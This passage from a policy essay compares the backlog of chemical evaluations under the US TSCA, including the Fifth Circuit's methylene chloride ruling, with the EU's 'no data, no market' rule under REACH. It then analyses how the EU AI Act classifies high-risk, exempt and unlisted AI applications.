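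The 20 evaluations that EPA started in December 2019 have run even later. One of them covers 1,2-dichloroethane, which is used to make vinyl chloride, and was due by mid-2023 at the latest. EPA published the final version on 5 May 2026, as Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) reports, and found an unreasonable risk to workers in 15 uses but none to consumers, the general population or the environment. EPA has yet to issue a rule.

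EPA also met its target of 20 low-priority chemicals in 2019. At the end of 2025, it had 42 existing chemicals at some stage of review. Marrapese and colleagues add 22 candidates for the next round and count "over 70 existing chemicals under consideration", although 42 and 22 make 64. They may also have included the ten chemicals that EPA had already restricted.

### What EPA has to evaluate

Three questions about evaluations have been unsettled since 2016, and EPA has changed its answers with each administration. It wrote one set into its procedural rule in 2024, then proposed to replace them in September 2025.

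| Question | 2024 rule | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Does EPA judge the chemical as a whole or each use? | The whole chemical | Each use |
| May EPA leave uses out of an evaluation? | No | Yes |
| Does EPA allow for gloves, respirators and other workplace controls? | It does not assume them | It takes them into account |

Whether EPA judges a chemical as a whole or use by use determines how much it has to prove. If it judges the whole chemical, a single finding of unreasonable risk allows a rule covering all the uses that contribute to that risk. If it judges each use separately, a solvent with 50 uses needs 50 findings, and any use without one stays on the market unrestricted.

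The proposal would also let EPA exclude uses and exposures that are "unlikely to result in unreasonable risk" (Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick, 2026, *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*). EPA would have to judge that a use was probably safe before evaluating it. That amounts to a small presumption of safety for certain kinds of use, in a law that Congress had rewritten to remove such a presumption. Still, there is a practical case for the change, because EPA is years behind and documenting trivial uses takes time away from dangerous ones. EPA gave the law's tight deadlines as one reason for reopening the rule.

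The states in the TCE case argue the opposite. Before 1976, each federal agency could control only the uses of a chemical within its own field, and the Senate report on TSCA described the new law as giving EPA authority "to look at the hazards in total". A worker may breathe in the same solvent at two jobs, or at work and in a contaminated basement at home, and an evaluation that considers each use separately can miss the combined exposure.

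The dispute over protective equipment is about whether EPA should assume that workers wear it. Assuming that every worker has a respirator removes many risks from the evaluation, including those to workers who have none, but assuming that nobody has one overstates the danger in well-run factories. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene*, EPA followed the 2024 rule and left protective equipment out of that evaluation, which found 11 uses that need regulating, but made clear that such equipment could reduce the risks. Measurements of how often workers use the equipment would be a better basis for the evaluation than either assumption.

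EPA planned to publish the final version of its 2025 proposal in April 2026. A court has since moved the law in the same direction, regardless of the final wording.

### The methylene chloride ruling

Methylene chloride is a solvent used to strip paint and degrease metal. EPA banned it in consumer paint removers in 2019. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that EPA's May 2024 rule prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict conditions. Air in those workplaces could contain no more than 2 parts per million of the solvent over eight hours, compared with the 25 that OSHA allows.

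East Fork Enterprises, Epic Paint and the American Chemistry Council sued, arguing that the rule went too far, while the Sierra Club sued for a stricter one. *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA* was the first court test of a restriction under the 2016 mandate, and it went to the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the asbestos ban in 1991.

EPA weakened its case in May 2025, when it told the court that it would no longer defend two positions from its brief (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025). At the June hearing, the judges asked about the policies that EPA had stopped defending.

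On 15 September 2026 the court unanimously vacated both the rule and EPA's finding of unreasonable risk, and sent them back to the agency. It rejected the Sierra Club's petition. The judges held that:

- EPA must show an unreasonable risk for each use, where it had made one finding for the whole chemical
- EPA had no substantial evidence for assuming that workers go without protective equipment, an assumption that also conflicted with OSHA's standards and EPA's own past practice
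- "to the extent necessary" limits EPA, and the agency had not shown that its bans and exposure limits were all needed to remove the unreasonable risk

Congress deleted "least burdensome" so that EPA would not have to justify every step beyond the mildest one, but the Fifth Circuit has now found a similar limit in the words that replaced it. The new limit is looser because EPA does not have to start with warning labels and work up, but it applies to each use separately, and the 2024 rule covered 53 uses. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, adds that the court found EPA's risk assessment inconsistent with the act's requirement to use the best available science. The agency may not play down information in its files without a robust justification. That is a fair demand of any regulator, but it favours whoever has the resources to supply that information.

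The ruling did not declare methylene chloride safe, and EPA can try again to regulate it. Until it does, the 2024 bans and exposure limits have no effect, ten years after EPA chose the solvent as one of its first ten chemicals to evaluate.

### What is left of the other rules

Opponents have challenged all five section 6(a) rules in court, and EPA has been rewriting several of them. The Fifth Circuit paused the PCE case in December 2025 so that EPA could reconsider its rule, including a workplace limit of 0.14 parts per million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025). In March 2026 EPA told the court it expected to propose a new version in the summer and finish it in 2027. The Eighth Circuit has also paused the case on carbon tetrachloride.

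The TCE rule is before the Third Circuit, where EPA has signalled that it intends to reconsider the parts that industry objects to. Two labor groups, the United Steelworkers and the AFL-CIO, had sued over the rule but dropped their case in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Unions Drop Lawsuit Over Solvent Rule to Focus on EPA's Revision* (2026) quotes them as explaining that the rewriting was "the better forum". Eighteen states and two environmental groups are now defending the rule, which EPA may abandon.

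Asbestos regulation has fared better so far. The 2024 rule covers chrysotile, the type that American industry still used, and the challenge to it was still before the Fifth Circuit in May 2026. That month the American Chemistry Council (2026) withdrew some of its objections to the rule but stood by its defence of other parts.

EPA can also lose in court for doing too little. In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in a case brought by the Yurok Tribe over EPA's rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant and one of the five persistent chemicals. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*, the judges found that EPA had failed to deal properly with exposure through waste and recycling, wastewater, and sewage sludge. The rule stays in force while EPA reconsiders it, because the parties asked for that.

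Congress could change the law again. Draft bills from early 2026 would affect old chemicals as well as new ones. The House draft tells EPA to review similar chemicals in groups, which could speed up reviews considerably. The Senate draft would narrow "conditions of use" to exclude hypothetical situations and misuse. It would also presume that a harmful exposure is not reasonably foreseeable where companies broadly apply controls against it, unless someone shows otherwise. Neither draft had become a formal bill by mid-2026. Members have introduced separate bills to ban the remaining uses of asbestos and to increase EPA's duties during evaluations.

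### The queue

The law requires EPA to keep at least 20 evaluations under way and allows up to three and a half years for each. At that pace, EPA would finish about 5.7 chemicals a year and take about 7,000 years to evaluate the roughly 40,000 on the active list.

EPA's actual pace has been slower. By the end of 2025 it had restricted ten chemicals and labelled 20 low priority, a total of 30 in nine and a half years. At that rate, getting through the list would take more than 12,000 years.

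These figures overstate the problem, because nobody proposes to evaluate every chemical on the list. Many of the 40,000 entered commerce after EPA had reviewed them as new. Companies make others in tiny amounts, or use them up inside closed equipment. Some belong to families whose members EPA could judge together. The size of the backlog depends almost entirely on how many chemicals need a full evaluation, and nobody knows that number.

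| Chemicals that would need a full evaluation | Number | Years at 20 per 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| The whole active list | 40,000 | 7,000 |
| Grandfathered chemicals in commerce at the reset, lowest estimate | 16,000 | 2,800 |
| High-volume chemicals in EPA's 1998 count | 2,863 | 500 |
| One active chemical in a hundred | 400 | 70 |
| The 2014 Work Plan | 90 | 16 |

According to the bottom rows, EPA could deal with the Work Plan chemicals by the early 2040s if it kept to its deadlines. That would cover most of the dangerous chemicals only if they are on the Work Plan, and EPA needed some reason to worry about a chemical before adding it. A chemical with no data goes to the back of the queue, whether it is harmless or not. In the 1980s PFOA would probably have been near the back, because the most worrying evidence about it was in DuPont's files.

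Harmless chemicals can leave the backlog in about a year, without an evaluation, if EPA labels them low-priority. EPA has done this for the 20 chemicals that Congress required, and Marrapese and colleagues doubt that it will have the time or resources for more. Even with the staff, EPA could not give the label to an untested chemical, because it needs enough information to show that the chemical is not high-priority. The shortage of test results therefore keeps most of the list from getting the label, as well as from entering evaluation.

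More money would help only up to a point. To evaluate even 16,000 chemicals, the lowest estimate, in 50 years, EPA would have to finish 320 a year, 56 times the pace the law sets. Each evaluation covers dozens of uses, and each rule that follows is likely to be challenged in court. Collecting basic test results goes much faster, as the voluntary programme for high-volume chemicals showed. These results would not replace an evaluation, but EPA could use them to identify which chemicals need one.

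### A success, measured against what?

Marrapese and colleagues, whose firm works for industry, call the reform a solid foundation for protecting health and the environment. They point out that EPA is evaluating and regulating more existing chemicals than at any time in TSCA's 50 years. That is true, but the earlier record is very weak, since EPA wrote only one lasting rule on its own initiative in forty years under the old law. They also want faster reviews, better data on how companies use chemicals, and more resources. They wrote in spring 2026, before the Fifth Circuit threw out one of the five rules they count as achievements.

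Public-health advocates mostly defend the 2016 law and criticize how EPA applies it. The Sierra Club thought the methylene chloride rule was too weak, the Yurok Tribe thought the same of the decaBDE rule, and the scientists who wrote to the Senate in August feared that Congress would undo the reform altogether. Their impatience is understandable, since the 42 chemicals under review at the end of 2025 were about one in a thousand of those on the market.

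The rules that have lasted best are those that did not require a risk evaluation. Of the five section 6(a) rules, the court has vacated one and EPA has moved to reopen three, leaving only the asbestos rule. The five rules on persistent chemicals came years earlier, and the one that a court sent back remains in force. Congress had already decided that persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic chemicals needed controlling, so EPA did not have to prove an unreasonable risk for each use. This approach could not clear the backlog, though, because it only works for chemicals that EPA already has a reasonable basis to call toxic, and no one has gathered that evidence for most of the list.

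## The opposite rule in Europe: "no data, no market"

The EU's list of untested old chemicals was longer than the American one. European rules from 1979 required tests only on new chemicals and exempted the 100,000 or so "existing" ones on the market by September 1981.

In 1993 the EU began to review chemicals already on the market. Companies sent in the data they already had on substances they made in large amounts, officials chose which substances to prioritize, and a member state wrote a full risk assessment of each priority substance. If a test was missing, officials had to justify asking for it. By 2000 the EU had put 141 substances on its priority lists, but only 27 had completed the process when the European Commission proposed REACH in 2003. At that pace, the 141 alone would have taken half a century. As under TSCA, officials did most of the work and companies lost nothing by waiting.

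REACH, in force since June 2007, gave most of the work to companies and set dates after which they could no longer sell a substance without doing it.

### What a company has to file

The ban on unregistered substances is in Article 5, headed "No data, no market". Each manufacturer or importer counts only its own tonnes towards the registration threshold of one tonne a year, so ten importers could each bring in 900 kilograms, nine tonnes in all, without registering.

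A company that reaches the threshold starts by asking ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, whether anyone has already registered the substance. ECHA received 5,131 such inquiries in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). If others have registered the substance, the newcomer joins them. One company, the lead registrant, files the hazard data for the whole group, and each of the others files its own details, such as its tonnage. Of the 9,030 registrations that ECHA counted for the 2013 deadline, 2,156 came from lead registrants, 6,161 from members of their groups and 713 from companies filing alone.

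Group members also share the costs. A latecomer may not repeat a test on vertebrate animals that another company has already done, and must pay a share of the existing study's cost instead. If the companies can't agree, ECHA can let the latecomer use the data. These rules address a common reason for not testing, which is that competitors would get the results for free.

The dossier must cover uses as well as hazards. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, a manufacturer must address the risks of every use its customers have told it about, but doesn't have to register uses it doesn't intend.

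How much data a company needs depends on its tonnage. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it, in simplified form.

| Tonnes a year | Main data added |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | Physical properties, irritation, skin allergy, gene mutations in bacteria, toxicity of a single dose, short tests on water fleas and algae |
| 10–100 | Toxicity of doses repeated over 28 days, a screening test for effects on reproduction, more gene tests, a short test on fish, a chemical safety report |
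| 100–1,000 | Doses repeated over 90 days, damage to the fetus, long-term tests on fish and water fleas, build-up in living things |
| 1,000 or more | A full study of reproduction, damage to the fetus in a second species, long-term tests on soil and sediment life, in some cases a cancer study |

By the second row, the list roughly matches the basic set of health tests that 71 of the 100 chemicals in *Toxic Ignorance* lacked.

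The bands keep the cost of testing roughly in proportion to sales, so a small producer doesn't have to spread the price of a two-generation animal study over a few tonnes. Tonnage is also a crude proxy for exposure. Twenty tonnes of a solvent that workers spray by hand may expose people to more of it than 2,000 tonnes that stay inside closed pipes.

Two concessions weakened these requirements. A company could register an old substance in the lowest band with little more than its physical properties and any data it already had, unless predictions pointed to certain hazards. In any band, a company may also replace a required test with an argument, for example that a similar substance has already passed the test or that a computer model predicts the result.

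### Ten years of deadlines

Companies that wanted extra time to register old substances first had to pre-register them in 2008 by sending a short notice with no safety data. In six months ECHA received more than 2.2 million notices from nearly 66,000 companies, fifteen times as many as it had expected, covering more than 100,000 substances, according to EUWID's *ECHA reports more than 2m pre-registrations for REACh* (2008).

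The first deadline, in November 2010, applied to substances at 1,000 tonnes or more, and to some especially hazardous ones at lower volumes. Substances at 100 tonnes or more followed in May 2013 and those at one tonne or more in May 2018. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH over 21000 substances registered* reports that 13,620 companies had registered 21,551 substances by the 2018 deadline.

About four in five of the pre-registered substances therefore never got a dossier. Some companies must have dropped a substance to avoid the cost, but pre-registration was free, so many had filed just in case. Other substances were exempt or sold in amounts under a tonne. The American inventory reset similarly showed that fewer than half the listed chemicals were still in commerce. Both official lists greatly overstated how many chemicals anyone would have had to test.

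The last deadline brought in the most new information. Companies registered 10,708 substances, 7,462 of them for the first time, according to ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018). Large companies filed 84% of the registrations in that round, although it was for small volumes.

In 2003 the Commission estimated the direct cost to industry at about €2.3 billion over eleven years. That was too low, as its later reviews found that companies had spent about that much by the second deadline. Even so, €2.3 billion spread over 21,551 substances is about €107,000 each, within the range of what EPA once spent writing a single test rule, before any testing. Costs vary widely by substance, because a dossier for 1,000 tonnes can require several long animal studies, while one for two tonnes may require none.

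The number of new chemicals a year has risen under REACH, which opponents had feared would stifle them. When the Commission proposed REACH, it counted about 2,700 new substances since 1981, a little over 120 a year. From 2021 to 2025, companies registered an average of 361 a year, according to *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*, a summary by the consultancy CIRS Group. The older rules applied from 10 kilograms and REACH applies from a tonne, so a like-for-like comparison would favour REACH even more. Markets also changed over those decades, but applying the same requirements to old and new substances does remove the advantage that Stavins described for incumbents.

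### What the data led to

ECHA has screened all the dossiers for substances above 100 tonnes. Between 2021 and 2025, the EU added or revised binding hazard classifications for 202 substances, 63 of them in the top categories for causing cancer, genetic damage or harm to reproduction. It also added 44 to its list of substances of very high concern, which now has 253.

The data can also clear a substance. In 2025 ECHA screened 119 substances that companies had registered above 100 tonnes for the first time or moved up into that range. It saw a possible need for a binding classification or a restriction for 18, about 15%. It also finished three assessments that had been waiting for data from its dossier checks, and in all three it concluded that no further action was needed. Under TSCA, a chemical without data could seldom be cleared this way.

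The 15% figure doesn't mean that 15% of all chemicals are dangerous, because these 119 are a small, recent group and ECHA was looking for a reason to act, not measuring harm. The figure also depends on the dossiers being accurate.

### Complete is not the same as correct

Registration with ECHA is closer to an acknowledgement of receipt than to approval, and few dossiers fail the agency's completeness check. ECHA rejected about 1% of those from the 2018 round. In 2025 it issued 13,600 positive registration decisions and 151 negative ones, and checked about a third of the submissions manually.

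When officials read the contents, they often find gaps. In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and Federal Environment Agency published a check of dossiers for substances at 1,000 tonnes or more and found that about a third fell short of the data requirements. These substances had the strictest requirements and came mostly from large companies. The hardest dossiers to judge were those in which a company had offered an argument in place of a test.

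ECHA's own checks had much worse results. In 2016 it opened 183 checks and asked for more information in 168, or about 92%, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). But ECHA mostly picks dossiers that look incomplete or substances it is concerned about, so this figure is a poor guide to the average dossier. The German figure is a better one, at least for the largest volumes.

Gaps like these led to an action plan in 2019. The European Commission (2019) proposed that ECHA check at least 20% of the dossiers in each tonnage band, up from 5%. ECHA undertook to launch checks on at least 30% of substances, by 2023 for those above 100 tonnes and by 2027 for the rest. By 2025 it had covered 34.5% of the substances above 100 tonnes. In five years it issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 more pieces of information.

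ECHA checked dossiers for 196 substances in 2025, bringing its total to 2,380, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*. At that rate, checking the rest would take nearly a century, although nobody plans to check them all. ECHA also checked 13 dossiers from companies that had left their group and filed alone, and almost all of the dossiers broke the rules. Sharing data therefore seems to improve quality as well as save money, though ECHA may have picked those 13 because it already doubted them.

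A company can keep selling while ECHA asks for the missing data. If the company doesn't answer, ECHA tells the national enforcement authorities, who decide what to do. CIRS Group notes a backlog in these follow-ups, and SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) reports that companies are slow to update old dossiers. A company loses its market at once if it has no dossier, but it may keep selling for years with a bad one. A registration scheme for AI systems would have the same weakness if the office in charge checked only that every field was filled in.

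### What registration leaves out

Companies do not have to register most polymers, which are long-chain molecules such as plastics, including Teflon. Teflon's building blocks generally need a dossier, but the finished material that people cook on does not. Polymers are exempt on the reasoning that large molecules rarely get into cells. This is true of many polymers, but it does not account for what they release when they wear down, burn or break up. The EU has since restricted microplastics separately.

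Registration also depends on customs officers. *REACH Regulation* (2026), a Council of the EU background paper for environment ministers, reports that inspectors in 29 countries recently carried out 2,603 checks on imports. They found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, and that 16% of the restricted substances they checked broke the rules. The inspectors chose their targets, so the shares among all imports may be lower. Parcels sent straight to online shoppers are making inspections harder, according to the paper. EU manufacturers that paid for tests can therefore face competition from importers that skipped them.

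### From data to a limit

To restrict a substance, the EU has to establish that it poses an unacceptable risk. A national government or ECHA writes the case, one expert committee assesses the risk, another assesses the costs and benefits, the Commission drafts a rule, and member states vote on it. The authorities bear the burden of proof throughout, and registration only makes it more likely that they have data to work with.

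PFOA went through this process. Germany and Norway proposed restricting it in October 2014, the EU adopted the restriction in 2017, and it took effect in July 2020. This took almost six years, even though the C8 Science Panel had already linked PFOA to several diseases. Still, the EU limited the manufacture and sale of PFOA, while American law had left this to a voluntary phase-out.

In January 2023 five national governments made a far larger proposal, to restrict PFAS as a whole group. REACH gives the two committees 9 and 12 months for their opinions, but by the end of 2025 neither had delivered one. ECHA says its committees have more work than they can sustain. Across all substances, they completed 11 opinions on restrictions in the five years to 2025, and none in 2025.

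The other route, authorisation, puts the burden of proof on the company, which needs permission for each use of a substance on the authorisation list, but this hasn't made the process quick. In five years ECHA recommended 19 substances for the list. It received about 230 applications, nearly 90% of them for chromium(VI), which causes cancer. A ruling by the European Court of Justice had led the companies that use it to apply one by one, which overloaded the system. In April 2025 ECHA proposed a general restriction on several chromium(VI) compounds instead. A company that applies on time can usually continue until it gets a decision, so here too, delay does the seller little harm.

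### The revision that the Commission dropped

In October 2020 the Commission announced that it would revise REACH. According to the Council's paper, the revision was meant to improve the dossiers, better identify the most hazardous substances, simplify authorisation and restriction, and deal with imports. The Daily Tribune's *EU drops plans to revise chemical rules* reports that campaigners hoped for stricter rules and that the Commission promised a proposal for 2022.

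The Commission put the proposal off several times. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected a first version on 26 September 2025. A month later the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told ministers there was no timeline, according to Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*. By then, EU leaders were calling for a revision to make the industry more competitive, which was not the purpose the Commission had announced in 2020.

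On 27 April 2026 Roswall told the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision at all, because industry, already struggling with energy prices and Asian competition, needed certainty. The Commission will instead amend the annexes of REACH through committees of national officials, a procedure in which Parliament does not vote as co-author of the text. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) concludes that this rules out registering polymers or reforming authorisation. The Commission could still require more data on low-volume substances, because those requirements are in the annexes.

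The industry association CEFIC and the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of campaign groups, are now arguing about the annexes. CEFIC calls its requests simplification. The EEB argues in *Debunking CEFIC's simplification agenda* (2026) that many of them would weaken the rules that generate hazard data. In *Too little, too late*, it uses the industry's own figures to argue that REACH accounts for less than 3% of regulatory costs. That is a campaigner's reading, but if it is roughly right, dropping data requirements would do little for a company whose main problem is its energy bill.

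The decision leaves the faults of 2018 mostly in place. The Commission has promised better enforcement, which may reduce the number of unregistered imports. Changes to the annexes seem less likely to shorten the path from a bad test result to a limit on the chemical, because the main text sets out the steps.

### The same rule without the files

A "no data, no market" rule depends on regulators having the data, as Britain's experience shows. When Britain left the EU's chemicals system at the start of 2021, it copied the text of REACH into its own law and let companies carry over their existing EU registrations, but most of the data did not come with them. British regulators therefore have little data on file for many of the substances on the market. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* explains that the regulator confined its compliance checks to substances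 new to registration, and completed 13 that year. The older registrations fall under transitional arrangements, so for now Britain has in effect grandfathered those chemicals, although the law was written to end that practice.

The EU rule changed who pays for safety data. European companies produced files on more than 21,000 substances in about ten years, mostly at their own expense, and much of the content is public on ECHA's website. By 2005, American officials had ordered tests on fewer than 200 grandfathered chemicals. Perhaps a third of the European files for the highest-volume substances had serious gaps in 2018, but in the American count of 1998, 93% of high-volume chemicals had missing or incomplete public data, even though that count covered fewer tests.

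The difference in limits is much smaller. The EU adopted 11 restrictions between 2022 and July 2026, with 6 more in the final stages, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). That is two or three a year, against about one a year for EPA since its 2016 reform. The real gap is wider, because some European restrictions cover a whole group of substances. European courts have also been less of an obstacle than the Fifth Circuit. Campaigners still complain, as in HEJSupport's *Progress in Chemicals Management Must Be Matched by Faster Action*, that many planned restrictions are late, and with reason. Companies that missed the 2018 deadline would have lost their market, but when a committee takes three years over a restriction, only the people exposed in the meantime are harmed.

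## How AI law treats applications it does not list

The AI Act uses the term "provider" for a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. Unlike a chemical company under REACH, a provider has very few obligations unless the system's use appears on one of the Act's lists. The provider determines for itself whether the use is listed, and usually nobody checks its answer.

The fullest guide to the lists is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out on 19 May, three and a half months after the Act's deadline. The Commission took comments until 23 July and, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. In early December, the text still appears to be a draft. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's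 Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but national authorities will probably use it as their starting point.

### Where a system ends up

The Act applies only to AI systems, meaning systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Software that follows only rules its programmers wrote can fall outside the Act, even if it does the same job.

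The next rules are bans on practices such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work. Few commercial products come close to these practices, though a further ban, on "nudification" tools, took effect on 2 December 2026.

A system can be high-risk through the product-safety route. Article 6 of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, sets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by certain EU laws, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, or a safety component of one. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Digital Omnibus clarified that features which only add convenience or efficiency are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger someone. For example, software that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger's arm is a safety component, but software that predicts which floor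 an empty lift should wait at is not. The Omnibus also removed machinery from this route and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which names particular uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
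- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the courts and elections

A system does not become high-risk just by belonging to one of these areas. The European Commission calls the list of uses exhaustive and says that most AI systems within the eight areas are not on it. For example, a tool that scores a person for a personal loan is high-risk, but under the draft guidelines a tool that scores a company's owner for a loan to the company is not.

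An AI system's classification depends on the use its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives providers a lot of influence over how their own systems are classified, which the European Commission tries to limit in two ways. First, the draft treats a general assistant as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service does not help if the marketing promotes them. Second, a customer that puts a system to a high-risk use, such as an employer that has a general chatbot rank job applicants, can take on the provider's duties. The second rule will be hard to enforce, because an authority has to learn what the employer is typing into the chatbot.

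Providers of some systems also have transparency duties, whatever the system's class. Providers of chatbots must ensure that people are told they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must ensure that the output is marked so that software can detect it. Neither duty requires a provider to find out whether its product causes harm.

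All other applications belong to the layer that the European Parliament's researchers label "not regulated". The label is slightly too strong, because all providers, and all organisations that use AI in their work, still have one duty, which is to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened even this duty, and under the new text nobody has to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

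### Three products

A company sells three AI products. One ranks job applicants, one converts their CVs into a standard format, and one is a chatbot that coaches people on exercise.

The ranking tool is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. It remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. In the draft guidelines' example, recruiters may override a list of the "top 5 candidates", but the tool's scores are still a main input to the decision. The provider must therefore carry out a conformity assessment before selling the tool. It does this itself, since among the Annex III uses only biometric systems currently require an outside assessor. A hiring tool is thus sold on the basis of its provider's own finding that it meets the requirements, much as a chemical is sold under REACH on the basis of a dossier its maker wrote.

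The CV converter is also a hiring tool, so Annex III covers it, but it can use the Article 6(3) exemption. The draft allows the exemption for converting file formats, sorting degrees into standard categories, and organising CVs in a database that recruiters can search. The converter would lose the exemption if it started to score candidates or compare them with the job description. It would also lose the exemption if the company sold it as part of its ranking tool, because the draft classifies the combined system as a whole.

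Annex III does not list exercise coaching. Its closest health entry is emergency triage, which the law firm Osborne Clarke thinks could cover a chatbot that assesses the urgency of mental health crises. The fitness chatbot could also be high-risk as a medical device, but EU law on those devices excludes software meant for lifestyle and well-being. A chatbot advertised for "general fitness" is therefore excluded, while one advertised for recovery after a heart attack probably is not, even if both give the same advice. A chatbot that guesses from a user's typed words that they are frustrated also remains unlisted, but if it guesses from their face or movements, the draft counts this as using biometric data, and emotion recognition based on biometric data is high-risk.

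| | Ranks applicants | Converts CVs | Coaches on exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use appears in Annex III | Yes | Yes | No |
| Class | High-risk | Exempt under Article 6(3) | Unlisted |
| Work before sale | Full conformity assessment | Short written self-assessment | None |
| Entry in the EU database | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must tell users that it is AI | Only if they interact with it | Only if they interact with it | Yes |

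In the last two columns, the paperwork does not match the possible harm. The converter might do real harm by garbling a degree title and losing someone an interview. The chatbot might urge a user with an undiagnosed heart condition to sprint, or encourage a teenager with an eating disorder to eat less. Yet the Act requires paperwork only for the converter, because the requirement depends on how close a product is to a listed use. The Act does not require the provider of an unlisted product to say how much damage the product could do.

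### The Article 6(3) exemption

A provider can declare that a system is not high-risk, although its use is in Annex III, if the system does any one of four things:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade that the pupil is applying for.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing a drafted text.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher whose marking has become inconsistent, and does not replace or influence the earlier human judgement without proper human review.
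4. It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing the files.

None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, health or performance at work. The draft applies this rule strictly. A tool that audits past hiring decisions using anonymous data can be exempt, but one that also evaluates the individual recruiters cannot.

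Article 6 describes exempt systems as those that do not pose a significant risk of harm, but the European Commission explains that there is no separate assessment of harm. A system that meets one of the four conditions qualifies, "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". The provider's written assessment has to state the system's purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition applies, and why the system does no profiling. It does not have to include test results or show how well the system works. The exemption therefore moves only a small part of the burden of producing evidence to the provider, and a CV converter that regularly misread degrees from outside Europe would still qualify.

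That may be a sensible saving for converters and appointment schedulers, and there are checks on abuse. A national authority can demand the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The draft also tells providers to read the conditions narrowly. But an authority has to find the system first, which is why the registration duty exists.

Providers must enter exempt systems in a public EU database before selling them, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* page. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this duty. Parliament and the Council kept it, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in the preamble to the Omnibus. But they deleted the requirements to list the countries where the system is on sale and to give a short summary of the provider's grounds for claiming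 the exemption.

The second deletion is more serious. An entry will still show the system's name, its purpose and the condition the provider relies on, but not the provider's argument. A journalist, a competitor or a rejected applicant could have compared that argument with the product. Now only an authority can see the argument, by asking for the full assessment. For systems used by police and border agencies, the entries are in a section that the public cannot open.

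The exemption also gives providers a reason to claim that Annex III doesn't cover their product. A provider that claims the exemption has to write an assessment and register, while one that decides its product is outside Annex III has to do neither and needn't even record its reasons. The draft guidelines show how close such calls can be. A tool that writes job descriptions from qualifications chosen by a recruiter is inside Annex III but exempt, whereas one that only flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements is outside it. A tool that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, but one that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker who runs it alone is outside the list, even though the software could be almost identical.

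### Nobody can count them

By 1982 EPA knew that about 62,000 chemicals had entered the market without review, because companies had reported them. Providers of unlisted AI applications report nothing, so no public body knows how many are on sale in Europe, who makes them or what they do. The EU database will cover high-risk and exempt systems, the two groups that already have some documentation.

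The available figures are estimates of how many AI systems are high-risk, and the share that is not high-risk has to be found by subtraction. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the Act assumed that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. In a 2022 survey of European AI start-ups by the German initiative appliedAI, about a third expected their own systems to be high-risk. In a study published in 2023, the appliedAI Institute for Europe examined 106 systems that companies use in departments such as personnel, marketing and purchasing. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share of that sample was therefore between 18% and 58%.

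These figures measure different things. The Commission's range was an assumption used to calculate costs, the start-ups were guessing about a law still under negotiation, and the 106 systems were not a random sample. Personnel software, which Annex III covers heavily, may have raised the high-risk share. All three estimates also predate the final wording of the Article 6(3) exemption, the draft guidelines and the Omnibus. The appliedAI study is the most useful, mainly for its 40% figure, which shows that specialists applying the draft law often could not tell whether a real product was high-risk.

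Even a reliable percentage would be a poor measure of exposure, because a fitness chatbot with ten million users and a ranking tool that a single employer uses each count as one system.

### Systems already on the market

Older high-risk systems can also avoid the duties under the grandfathering rule in Article 111(2) of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, sets the cut-off at the start of the high-risk rules, which is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

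The exemption covers organisations that use a system as well as its provider, because Article 111(2) refers to "operators", a term that includes both. An employer that buys an old ranking tool in 2030 therefore avoids the duties that would come with a newer one, such as assigning a competent person to oversee it and telling applicants about its use.

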